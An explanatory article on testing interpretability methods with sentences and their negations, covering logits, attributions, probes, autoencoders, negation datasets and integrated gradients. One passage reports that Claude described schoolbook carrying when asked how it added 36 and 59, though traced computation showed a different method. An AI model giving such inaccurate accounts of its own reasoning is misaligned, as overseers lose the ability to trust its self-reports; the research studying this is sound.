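# Testing explanation methods on sentences and their negations

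## What is an explanation method, and why test one on negated sentences?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Anyone with access to the model can inspect every number in that calculation, but the numbers alone do not show why it produced one word instead of another. An explanation method is a procedure for finding out why a model gave an output, or what its internal state represents during the calculation. People want such methods because they have to decide when to rely on a model's answer, and a model can give the right answer for reasons that will not hold in the next case.

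One way to test an explanation method is to run it on a negation pair, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird." The sentences in a pair differ only in the negation and any grammatical changes it requires. Because the wording hardly changes while the meaning reverses, the pair may help distinguish methods that track what the model does with the meaning from methods that track only the surface wording.

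### Predictions, logits and activations

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "A robin is a", it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. This score is the token's logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary. The total is the same for every candidate, so the gap between two logits fixes the ratio between the two probabilities:

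$$\frac{p(\text{bird})}{p(\text{tree})} = e^{\,\text{logit(bird)} - \text{logit(tree)}}$$

Suppose "bird" has a logit of 9 and "tree" a logit of 4. The gap of 5 makes "bird" about 148 times as probable as "tree". If adding "not" lowers "bird" to 7 and raises "tree" to 5, the ratio drops to about 7. The negation changes the scores a lot, but "bird" is still more probable.

The robin sentences come from a 1983 experiment on human readers by the psychologist Ira Fischler and colleagues. Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT on them, an early language model that fills in a blank instead of continuing a text. For "A robin is a", the larger version of BERT ranked "bird" first and "robin" second. For "A robin is not a", it ranked "robin" first and "bird" second. Almost any noun truthfully completes the negated sentence, so Ettinger compared BERT's probabilities for a true completion and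 a false one, such as "tree" and "bird", instead of scoring it on one right answer. BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in every affirmative sentence of this simple kind and in none of the negated ones. In Fischler's readers, the N400, an electrical brain response that grows when a word is unexpected, similarly did not adjust to the negation.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns its input into logits through a series of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. Each layer adds something to these activations, partly through attention, which copies information from other positions, and partly through a block that transforms the information already at that position. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the final state as the sum of the token's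 starting representation and everything the layers have added, and the logits are computed from that sum. In "A robin is not a", the prediction comes from the position of the last "a", so any effect of "not" has to reach that position through attention.

### The kinds of explanation

Some methods explain a model's output in terms of its input. The most common form is attribution, which gives each input word a score for how much it contributed to the output, so "A robin is not a" gets five scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) surveys ways to compute these scores. A researcher can delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes, or use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's numerical representation. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a word's average effect on the output over all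 subsets of the other words.

An interaction is the part of two words' joint effect that their separate effects do not account for. Sun gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Scoring each occurrence separately cannot show that the two match. Separate scores may also be inadequate for negation, since "not" means little without the words it negates.

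Other methods describe an activation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a trained network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of directions, called features, from a large learned stock:

$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i f_i$$

Here *x* is the activation, each *f* is a feature and nearly all the weights α are zero. Zhou and colleagues use the technique because a single block in a modern model often has more than 10,000 internal values, while a sparse autoencoder can bring the number of active features below 100. Somebody still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

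A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary prose instead of using a stock of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a version developed at the AI company Anthropic. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

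### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can look right and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often conflate faithfulness with plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person would expect.

Mental arithmetic provides a clear example of an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how researchers traced the computation inside the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. They found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit exactly, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools,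 which involves carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. The tracing technique recovers only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so it is better evidence that these two paths exist than that there are no others.

Researchers can also measure the two qualities separately. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, asked four models to classify film reviews and pick out the words behind each classification. They also computed attributions for the same classifications, using a method that passes the output score back through the network. To test plausibility, they measured agreement with words that human annotators had marked, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the English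 reviews, three of the four models' own selections scored between 0.53 and 0.60, while the attributions scored close to zero. To test faithfulness, they masked the selected words and measured how far the model's confidence fell. The two kinds of explanation scored about equally. The masking test may have been insensitive here, because the attributions often put most of their weight on the task instructions rather than the review.

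*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison, with other attribution methods and mostly other tasks, but reaches a different ranking. Attributions agreed with people more often than the models' own selections did, especially after further training on the task, and were also more faithful. One example pairs "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" with "There are ten children playing". Human annotators marked "five" and "ten" as the reason the sentences contradict each other. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, picked "children" and "playing". A choice that looks silly to people can still be faithful, so a researcher has to mask those words and see whether the model's verdict changes.

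### Why nobody has the answer key

Agreement with human annotators is easy to compute because people can say which words they think matter. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can list the words the model actually relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, there is no set of correct explanations to train a method on, and using human labels shifts the assessment back toward plausibility. A good method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

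An explanation can also be useful without showing how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, ignore the others and make better decisions, although every highlight was random. The risk of being misled by a plausible explanation is probably greater with language than with most material. Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that readers use their own sense of how language works to fill the gaps in an explanation. They cite experiments in which even random highlighting raised people's trust in a model's predictions. Someone who looks at the scores for "A robin is not a" expects "not" to have a high score, and is likely to approve of a method that gives it one,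 whether or not the model used the word.

Written descriptions of activations have the same problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that the company cannot directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Reconstruction is an imperfect substitute for that check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training objective does not require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, therefore rates descriptions as "plausible" rather than "true".

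### What a negation pair offers

Comparing two inputs avoids part of this difficulty. The researcher changes a sentence in a known way, records what the model does, and checks whether the explanation changes to match. This does not require knowing the correct explanation of either sentence.

Negation is a useful change to make because it reverses a sentence's truth conditions, the circumstances in which it is true, while barely changing its words or topic. A common measure of word overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two together. "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird" share four words out of five, an overlap of 0.8. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which have the same subject and predicate and are both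 about the colour of a horse, but whatever makes one true makes the other false. (An unfinished sentence such as "A robin is a" has no truth value, so negating it instead reverses which completions would be true.) An explanation that depends only on word overlap or topic should barely change from one sentence to the other. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, chose negation pairs for these reasons when comparing attribution methods, and took their sentences from Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2022), in *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models*.

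*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrases, by contrast, as pieces of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. "Robins are birds" is roughly a paraphrase of "A robin is a bird", but the two share no exact word forms, so their overlap is 0. Comparing the two kinds of pair might suggest that a method that tracks meaning should react more to the negation than to the paraphrase.

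That comparison can mislead when one text shares more words with the original than the other does. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) shows this for embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to judge whether two whole texts are alike. People usually reverse a statement by lightly editing it, so the reversals in the study had an average overlap with the originals of about 0.715, compared with about 0.062 for full restatements of the same content. In all 180 comparisons of such texts, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did. This mostly reflected how many words had changed, and did not prove that embeddings ignore negation. When the overlap was equal, the difference disappeared or reversed, and the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The study did not test explanation methods, but any method that responds to wording could mislead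 in the same way.

### The model may ignore the negation

An explanation describes the model, and the model may not respond when a sentence's meaning is reversed. Controlling the wording or choosing different sentences does not remove this difficulty. Amara and colleagues give the example of Mistral 7B, an open model that continues both "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a" with "super". If "not" had little effect on that prediction, a faithful explanation would look much the same for both sentences, and a reader who expected a difference would wrongly give it a lower score.

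Recent models still often give the same answer when a question is negated. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) inserted a negation into questions that eight models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, between 37 and 71% of the answers stayed the same, such as "Madrid" for both versions of this question. Two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated their answers in about 40% and about 52% of cases, respectively.

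A model's answer can also stay the same when its internal computation changes. Zhou and colleagues found that some open models complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", even though the negation nearly always shifted the logits toward the correct answer across their test sentences. Whether an explanation should change therefore depends on what the model did with "not", which researchers have to measure separately.

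## What do the negation datasets contain, and how small is the change?

The negation pairs in Amara and colleagues' SyntaxShap test come from a collection that Kalouli and colleagues built for masked models such as BERT, which fill in blanks. The collection has 1,272 pairs of sentences that conflict in meaning. Of these, 534 conflict because of a negation, 500 contrast "or" with "and", and 238 contrast quantifiers, as in "All cars have an ___" and "No car has an ___".

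The researchers wrote templates and filled them with family relations, places, occupations and everyday facts from existing databases. The negation pairs use "not", "no" or the contrast between "with" and "without":

- "Cairo is located in ___" and "Cairo is not located in ___"
- "A guitar has ___" and "A guitar does not have ___"
- "A chair has ___" and "A chair has no ___"
- "A cat sees with ___" and "A cat sees without ___"

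The blank comes last in all of these, so a model that continues a text can use the same sentences up to the blank.

Kalouli and colleagues chose such pairs because a sentence and its negation have disjoint truth conditions, which means that no situation makes both of them true. "Maria is a mother" places Maria in the set of mothers, and "Maria is not a mother" places her in the complement of that set, which contains everything else. For a general statement, such as "A mom is a mother" and its negation, the same applies to the whole set of moms:

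$$\text{MOM} \subseteq \text{MOTHER} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{MOM} \subseteq \overline{\text{MOTHER}}$$

As long as any moms exist, these two statements cannot both be true. A word that makes one sentence of a pair true should therefore not make the other true, and a model that gives the same word for both has apparently ignored the negation.

The researchers tested BERT and two of its variants, ALBERT and RoBERTa. BERT's first choice for the blank was the same word in 46% of the negation pairs, compared with 42% for ALBERT and 38% for RoBERTa. The figures hardly changed, at 47, 42 and 41%, when the researchers counted the first ten choices instead of one. All three models are tiny by current standards, so these numbers are mostly of historical interest.

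Overlap is also an imperfect measure of error. "Job" is a sensible ending for both "Maria is a mother with a ___" and the version with "without", because nothing in either sentence identifies Maria. The two answers would contradict each other only if the sentences described the same woman, and nothing tells a model that sees them separately that they do. Low overlap can be misleading too. ALBERT gave similar words for all the affirmative sentences and a different set of similar words for all the negated ones, almost regardless of what the sentences were about. A model can therefore keep its overlap low by reacting only to the negation.

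Kalouli and colleagues regard overlap as indirect evidence, and built a second set in which they could judge each prediction directly. It has 2,780 sentences, 310 of them negated, each with a list of forbidden words. The list for "A mom is not a ___" includes "mother", "woman" and "daughter", and the list for "A bird flies without ___" includes "wings". The models often chose a forbidden word first, but their ranking depended on the kind of negation. With "not", BERT did so 41% of the time, ALBERT 14% and RoBERTa 48%. With "without", the rates were 51%, 38% and 21%. A single score for negation would have hidden the fact that RoBERTa did worst of the three with "not" and best with "without".

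The researchers also looked for a cause by comparing the models' internal representations of the predicted word and of each word in the sentence. When the predicted word was closely related to the subject, as "wings" is to "bird", its representation tended to share little with that of the negation or quantifier. They suggest that strong associations between content words weaken the effect of the small words around them on the model's prediction. They found only a correlation, and did not intervene in the models to test this explanation.

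### Larger and more varied collections

Kalouli and colleagues extended an earlier set, negated LAMA, which Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze introduced in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019). LAMA is a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. The negated version inserts "not" into them, giving pairs such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". In sets like these, the negation nearly always matters to the answer, so a model could do well by changing its answer whenever "not" appears, without identifying what the negation applies to.

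Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs*, included cases where the negation doesn't affect the correct answer. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They took existing test sentences that contained a negation, removed the negation, corrected the grammar by hand and judged the relation again. In English, this changed the correct answer for 69.4% of the pairs. In the rest, the negation is label-preserving, meaning that the answer is the same with or without it. For example, "The rabbis were not impressed by these signs" entails that the rabbis saw the signs, and so does "The rabbis were impressed by these signs".

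*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) uses whole paragraphs from Wikipedia. Paid workers chose a paragraph with a negated statement and wrote three new versions of it. One paraphrased the statement, for example by replacing "not homogeneous" with "heterogeneous", another changed what the negation applied to, and the third made the statement affirmative. The workers then answered the same questions about every version. Making the statement affirmative changed 77.7% of the answers, so the set also contains label-preserving negations. The paragraphs are long, though, and workers sometimes had to edit other sentences to keep the paragraph consistent.

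Two other datasets focus on where the negation applies. Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Not another Negation Benchmark*, collected sentences such as "They saw not one but three dolphins" from an account of English negation by the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Rodney Huddleston. They then made roughly five slightly altered versions of each sentence, using ten kinds of edit. Each test item in *Thunder-NUBench*, by Yeonkyoung So, Gyuseong Lee and colleagues (2025), has a sentence and four options: the correct negation, a paraphrase, a sentence with the negation in the wrong place, and a statement that conflicts with the original for some other reason.

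Researchers can build much larger datasets by generating sentences automatically. *This is not a Dataset* (2023) presents about 400,000 statements of common knowledge, each true or false. Yoon and colleagues inserted four negative expressions into questions from six existing benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and images. Their 105,048 pairs come from at most about 31,700 questions, since each question can appear in up to four pairs.

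In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) wanted tighter control instead, so they had a language model write short pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". This dataset is called Mini-minus-4. A companion dataset, FLORES-minus-4, negates longer sentences from a translation benchmark.

The collections by Hartmann and colleagues and by Ravichander and colleagues deliberately include negations that don't change the label. *CONDAQA* and *Thunder-NUBench* include paraphrases. The fill-in-the-blank sets include neither.

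| Source | Size and unit | Kind of negation | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* | LAMA questions with and without "not" | "not" | Affirmative version of each question |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Pairs of inference problems in five languages, with 685 uses of "not" in the English part | Varied, including "never", "nobody" and "unable" | Label-preserving negation in 30.6% of English pairs |
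| Kalouli and colleagues | 534 negation pairs | "not", "no", "without" | Separate set with forbidden words |
| Truong and colleagues | 258 inference problems | Mostly negation of part of a clause | Small edits that move, add or remove the negation |
| Ravichander and colleagues | 14,182 questions with answers | More than 200 negative expressions | Paraphrases, changes of scope and label-preserving negation |
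| *This is not a Dataset* | About 400,000 sentences | Several forms, in about two-thirds of the sentences | Both true and false statements |
| So and colleagues | 3,772 sentences with negations and 1,261 test items | Negation of the whole sentence | Paraphrase, misplaced negation and conflicting statement in every test item |
| Yoon and colleagues | 105,048 pairs | "not", "n't", "never", "by no means" | Checks of grammar, ambiguity and scope |
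| Nguyen and colleagues, Mini-minus-4 | 350 pairs in each of four languages and 100 in each of four more | One standard form per language | Same words and structure apart from the negation |
| Nguyen and colleagues, FLORES-minus-4 | 216 items, each in four languages | Standard negation of the main verb | Checks of meaning, scope and naturalness |

### How small is the change in wording?

Researchers often call such sentences minimal pairs, but the size of the change varies even within one collection. In the four pairs from Kalouli and colleagues, the word overlap (Jaccard index) is 0.8 for the sentences about Cairo, 0.75 for the chair, 0.6 for the cat and 0.33 for the guitar. The guitar pair scores so low because English usually needs a form of "do" to negate an ordinary verb, so "has" becomes "does not have", which adds two words and changes a third.

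There are two ways to avoid this, and both have drawbacks. Nguyen and colleagues restricted their English sentences to forms of "be" and to verbs with "can", "will" or "should", which take "not" directly. Negating a sentence then only adds "not", but the restriction leaves out most of the ways English speakers negate a verb. Yoon and colleagues kept ordinary verbs and put "do" into the affirmative version as well, turning "Who influenced the field of work of Vail Thorne?" into "Who did influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?" before adding "not". The two versions then differ by one word, but the affirmative question is no longer the one people would normally ask.

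Inserting even one word adds at least one token and shifts every later word. An attribution method returns four scores for "A robin is a" but five for "A robin is not a". The Shapley value of "robin" is an average over the 8 subsets of the other three words in the first case, and over the 16 subsets of the other four in the second. When Yoon and colleagues compare activations, they match each word with its counterpart in the other sentence and leave out the inserted negation.

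Matching the words does not undo the shift in position, and some models react to changes that don't affect meaning. Kalouli and colleagues noticed that an extra space between two words could change RoBERTa's predictions. A difference between the two sentences in a pair may therefore come partly from the extra token rather than the negation. Pairs that swap "with" and "without" mostly avoid this problem because the number of words stays the same.

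Negation changes sentences differently in other languages. French puts two words around the verb, as in "Nous n'aimons pas cette chanson" ("We do not like this song"). In Chinese, a model may treat the negation and the word after it as a single token, so negating a sentence replaces a token instead of adding one.

Sometimes the grammar also forces a change elsewhere in the sentence. When Hartmann and colleagues removed the negation from "Newsweek has never written anything about the Hamptons", they had to change "anything" to "something". Nguyen and colleagues allow such forced changes in FLORES-minus-4 but reject a sentence if the result sounds strained. They began with 1,012 sentences and kept 795 as candidates. Their model could negate 439 of these, and 216 passed every check in all four languages. Those 216 are probably simpler than the average natural sentence.

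### What does the negation deny?

A small change in wording does not guarantee an exact reversal of meaning. Logicians call two statements contradictory if exactly one of them must be true, and contrary if they cannot both be true but can both be false. "All birds can fly" and "No bird can fly" are contraries, and both are false. So are "An individual was born in France" and "An individual was born in Italy" for someone born in Spain, if both describe the same person. So and colleagues use this second pair to show that two sentences can conflict without either being the negation of the other. (They label such options "contradiction", following the usage in natural language inference, which covers any two statements that cannot both be true.)

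The same distinction applies to opposites. "Dead" means "not alive", but "unhappy" is stronger than "not happy", since a person can be neither happy nor unhappy.

Adding "not" to a general statement may also produce a contrary. The two statements then have disjoint truth conditions, so they cannot both be true, but they can both be false. In the set notation of Kalouli and colleagues, "A bird is a pet" means that all birds are pets, and "A bird is not a pet" means that none are. Both are false because some birds are pets and others are not. A researcher who labels the affirmative sentence false therefore cannot automatically label the negated one true.

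Another complication is scope, the part of the sentence that a negation applies to. Sentence negation denies the main statement, while local negation affects only part of it. "The man who does not own the car is my neighbor" still implies that some man is the speaker's neighbor. In "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", an example from Truong and colleagues, the woman did feel betrayed. Moving the negation by a few words can change what a sentence implies. For example, "She didn't promise to help him" leaves open whether she promised *not* to help him.

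Sentences with two main clauses are harder still. To negate "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", it is not enough to put "not" into the second half, because the result still claims that he submitted the report. The negation of a statement joined by "and" says that at least one part is false:

$$\neg(P \land Q) \equiv \neg P \lor \neg Q$$

The correct negation is therefore "He did not submit the report or he did not attend the meeting". So and colleagues wrote their negations by hand because language models often negated only part of the sentence when asked to negate all of it. Any dataset that relies on a model to write the pairs may contain the same error.

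Scope was also the main reason Yoon and colleagues discarded pairs. They built 126,756 and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, check them. It rejected 17.1%, nearly always because the negation did not apply to the original statement as a whole. Of these scope failures, 84.3% involved "never", which adds a meaning about time, as in "What is never the capital of India?" instead of "What is not the capital of India?" People also found scope difficult to judge. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 240 pairs, and all three agreed about scope in 77% of cases, compared with almost 99% for ambiguity.

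With some verbs, "not" appears in one clause but applies to another. "I don't think it rained" usually means "I think it didn't rain". Nguyen and colleagues excluded sentences with "think", "believe" and "seem" from FLORES-minus-4 for this reason.

Finally, negating a sentence normally doesn't change what it presupposes, or takes for granted. "Joe isn't sick with covid again" means that Joe isn't ill now, but still implies that he was ill before. The question "Has Joe had covid?" therefore has the same answer for the sentence and its negation. A model that gives the same answer for both may have interpreted the negation correctly.

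### Why "A father is not a ..." has no single right ending

"A father is not a ___" is grammatical but odd. People usually deny something that a listener might otherwise believe, and the start of this sentence gives no hint of what that might be. Someone might write "A father is not a babysitter" to make a point, but hardly anyone would have a reason to write "A father is not a bicycle", even though it is just as true. Models learn from text that people had a reason to write, so they may have seen few sentences like the bicycle one. The checks in Yoon and colleagues' dataset do not remove this oddness, because the instructions were to judge whether a question was grammatical and ignore whether it was natural.

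The affirmative sentence has a few obvious endings, such as "parent" and "man". A negated sentence such as "A robin is not a" has no single right answer, so researchers need another way to score the predictions.

Kalouli and colleagues list forbidden words, which are wrong endings for a sentence, instead of listing right ones. The list suits a masked model, which has to put a single word before a full stop. It is less suitable for a model that continues a text, because a forbidden word can start a sensible phrase, as in "A mom is not a woman who gives up easily". The word "super", which Mistral 7B produced after both "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a", is ambiguous in the same way, because a writer could reasonably go on to say that a mom is a superhero or that a mom is not a superhuman. Producing the same next word for both sentences is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than giving the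 same complete answer.

Yoon and colleagues compare complete answers, so they don't need a list. They first check whether the answer changed when they negated the question, and then whether the new answer is of the right kind, such as a city for a question about a capital. They do not check whether the new answer is true. If the original question has several correct answers, a model could wrongly get credit for replacing one with another, so for their questions about fictional families, they kept only those with exactly one correct answer.

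If several words are about equally likely to end a sentence, a small shift in the logits can change which one ranks first. Attributions for the top word would then explain different words in the affirmative and negated sentences, and the two sets of scores could differ for that reason alone.

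## What should happen to an explanation when its sentence is negated?

Testing an explanation method on a negation pair means checking whether the model's output changed and whether the explanation changed, which gives four possible results.

| | Explanation stays similar | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays the same | Fits a faithful method, but a method whose explanations never change also gets this result | Either the method is unfaithful, or the model reached the same output in a different way |
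| Output changes | The explanation leaves out something that affected the output | Fits a faithful method, but a method that assigns random scores also gets this result |

A method looks worst when negating the sentence changes the output but not the explanation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines consistency as the property that two inputs with the same explanation should also have the same prediction. If "contains a zebra" explains why a classifier labelled one photograph "savannah", another photograph with that explanation should get the same label. Two inputs with different predictions should therefore have different explanations.

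Even so, an explanation that breaks this rule may be incomplete rather than false. For example, if a model only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every input. This explanation is accurate, but a reader cannot tell from it which output the model gave.

If negating a sentence changes both the output and the explanation, the explanation may have changed by chance, because many attribution methods rely on random sampling. These include SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a weighted sum to the resulting outputs. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran such methods 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. SHAP's scores were practically identical across runs on two of the datasets but not on the others,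 and LIME was generally less stable. A difference between the explanations of two sentences therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between repeated runs on one sentence.

The result also depends on what counts as a change in the output. In the earlier example with "bird", adding "not" changed the logits but not the top word. A sensible test measures the change in the quantity that the method explains. If the attributions explain the logit of "bird", the researcher should compare that logit in both sentences, even if another word ranks first in one of them.

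### Does a new meaning require a new explanation?

An explanation doesn't have to change when its sentence is negated, even though the meaning reverses, because the model may ignore the negation. In the extreme case, a model deletes every "not" before processing the sentence. For "A robin is not a", a faithful attribution method would then give "not" a score of zero and the other four words the same scores as in "A robin is a".

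*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally requires a feature's attribution score to be zero if the model's output never depends on that feature. A real model's output is rarely completely independent of a word such as "not", which may have almost no effect on one prediction and a large effect on another.

Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, argues that different inputs need different explanations, except when they differ only in a feature the model ignores. In a negation pair, that feature could be "not", so the researcher has to check whether the model ignores it before applying the rule.

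### Can one output have two explanations?

A weaker rule is that the explanation should stay similar if the output does. This rule assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption researchers commonly make, but they don't endorse it. The coherency measure that Amara and colleagues use is one version of the rule.

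The weaker rule works for the model that deletes "not", but it fails when a model reaches the same output in two different ways. Suppose a model continues "A mom is a" with "super" because it associates moms with superheroes, and continues "A mom is not a" with "super" because "not a superhuman" is a common phrase in its training text. A faithful method should emphasise "mom" in the first sentence and "not" in the second. Under the weaker rule, a researcher would count this difference against the method.

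The same thing can happen in a model with only two inputs. Let *n* be 1 if a film review contains "not", and let *b* be 1 if its adjective is "bad" instead of "good". The model scores how negative the review is:

$$f(n,b) = n + b - 2nb$$

"The film was bad" and "The film was not good" both score 1. "The film was good" scores 0 because *n* and *b* are both 0. "The film was not bad" also scores 0, but because its terms cancel out (1 + 1 − 2).

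In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) analysed a network that computes this kind of function, known as exclusive or. They found that integrated gradients, an attribution method described below, gave identical scores to the two inputs with output 0, while measuring the interaction between the features distinguished them. Integrated gradients passes the weaker rule, but it does so because it fails to distinguish these two inputs.

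Trained language models can also switch between ways of reaching an answer. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a film-review classifier in two parts. One part selected about 20% of the words, and the other classified the review from those words alone. They then searched for near-synonym swaps that kept the verdict the same but changed the selected words as much as possible. When they altered 10% of the words, 31.8% of the reviews had a version in which the new selection shared no words with the old one, even counting synonyms as the same word. This rose to 50.5% when they altered 20%.

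These are worst cases found by a deliberate search, so they do not show how often ordinary edits have this effect. The classifier also had only two possible verdicts, so, as Ju and colleagues point out, even random reasoning would give the same verdict half the time. Two sentences are less likely to get the same next word by chance, because the model chooses from many thousands of tokens. The weaker rule is therefore probably safer for next-word prediction than for classification, but still not a reliable test of an individual pair.

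### The sensitivity axiom and integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that reliably distinguished a badly behaved model from a bad attribution method, so they proposed axioms instead. These are properties that any attribution method should have, whatever the model does.

The most relevant axiom here is sensitivity, which compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that usually represents the absence of information. If the two differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.

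Plain gradients violate this axiom. Consider a model with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x)$$

The function's output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero because the function is flat there. The gradient method therefore gives *x* no credit for the change.

Integrated gradients avoids this by measuring the gradient all the way along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*. The score of feature *i* is

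$$A_i(x,x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moved. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

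This agreement follows from a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i A_i(x,x') = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness implies the sensitivity axiom. If only one feature differs, that feature has to account for the whole difference.

### What if the affirmative sentence is the baseline?

A negation pair seems ideal for this method, because the affirmative sentence can serve as the baseline for the negated one. Assume for now that the two sentences have the same number of tokens and differ only at the position of "not". Every other word has the same embedding in both, meaning the same list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input. For these words the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so their scores are zero whatever the integral is. By completeness, "not" gets everything that remains:

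$$A_{\text{not}} = f(x) - f(x')$$

A word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. If "not" lowers the logit of "bird" from 9 to 7, "not" scores −2 and every other word scores 0.

The method passes this test by construction, so the pass is no evidence that it gives any insight into the model. It would single out the same word for any model whose output changed at all. A researcher could get the same number by running the model on both sentences and subtracting one output from the other. A score of −2 could come from a model that processed the negation correctly or from one that merely reacted to an unfamiliar word.

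Shapley values give the same result with this baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a version in which absent features take their values from a single reference input. If that reference is the affirmative sentence, adding a shared word to any subset doesn't change the output. Adding "not" always changes it by $f(x) - f(x')$, so that is the word's average effect.

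The affirmative sentence is still a legitimate baseline. Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase among the possible references for text, and a negated version answers a reasonable question: why did the model give this output instead of the one it gives for the other sentence? But Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal, and for text they use embeddings filled with zeros. If the all-zero baseline has the same output for both sentences, completeness fixes only the totals:

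$$\sum_i A_i(\text{negated}) - \sum_i A_i(\text{affirmative}) = f(\text{negated}) - f(\text{affirmative})$$

With this baseline, the method could assign the drop of 2 to "not", subtract it from the score of "robin", or spread it over the whole sentence. Some of these divisions may describe the model better than others, so the choice of division is worth testing. A change in the scores is still uninformative by itself, because their totals must differ whenever the outputs do.

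Dasgupta and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that SHAP always satisfies their consistency property, and they show that LIME does not. SHAP therefore cannot give the same explanation for two different outputs, as long as the researcher explains the same word from the same starting value and compares the raw scores. If the researcher compares only the order of the words, the explanation can still appear unchanged, because halving every score, for example, changes the total but not the order.

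### An inserted word has no counterpart

The derivation assumed that the sentences had the same length, but inserting "not" makes the negated sentence longer. Integrated gradients subtracts the baseline from the input position by position, so the researcher has to fill the gap somehow:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated sentence | A | robin | is | not | a |
| Affirmative, blank at the end | A | robin | is | a | (blank) |
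| Affirmative, blank in place of "not" | A | robin | is | (blank) | a |

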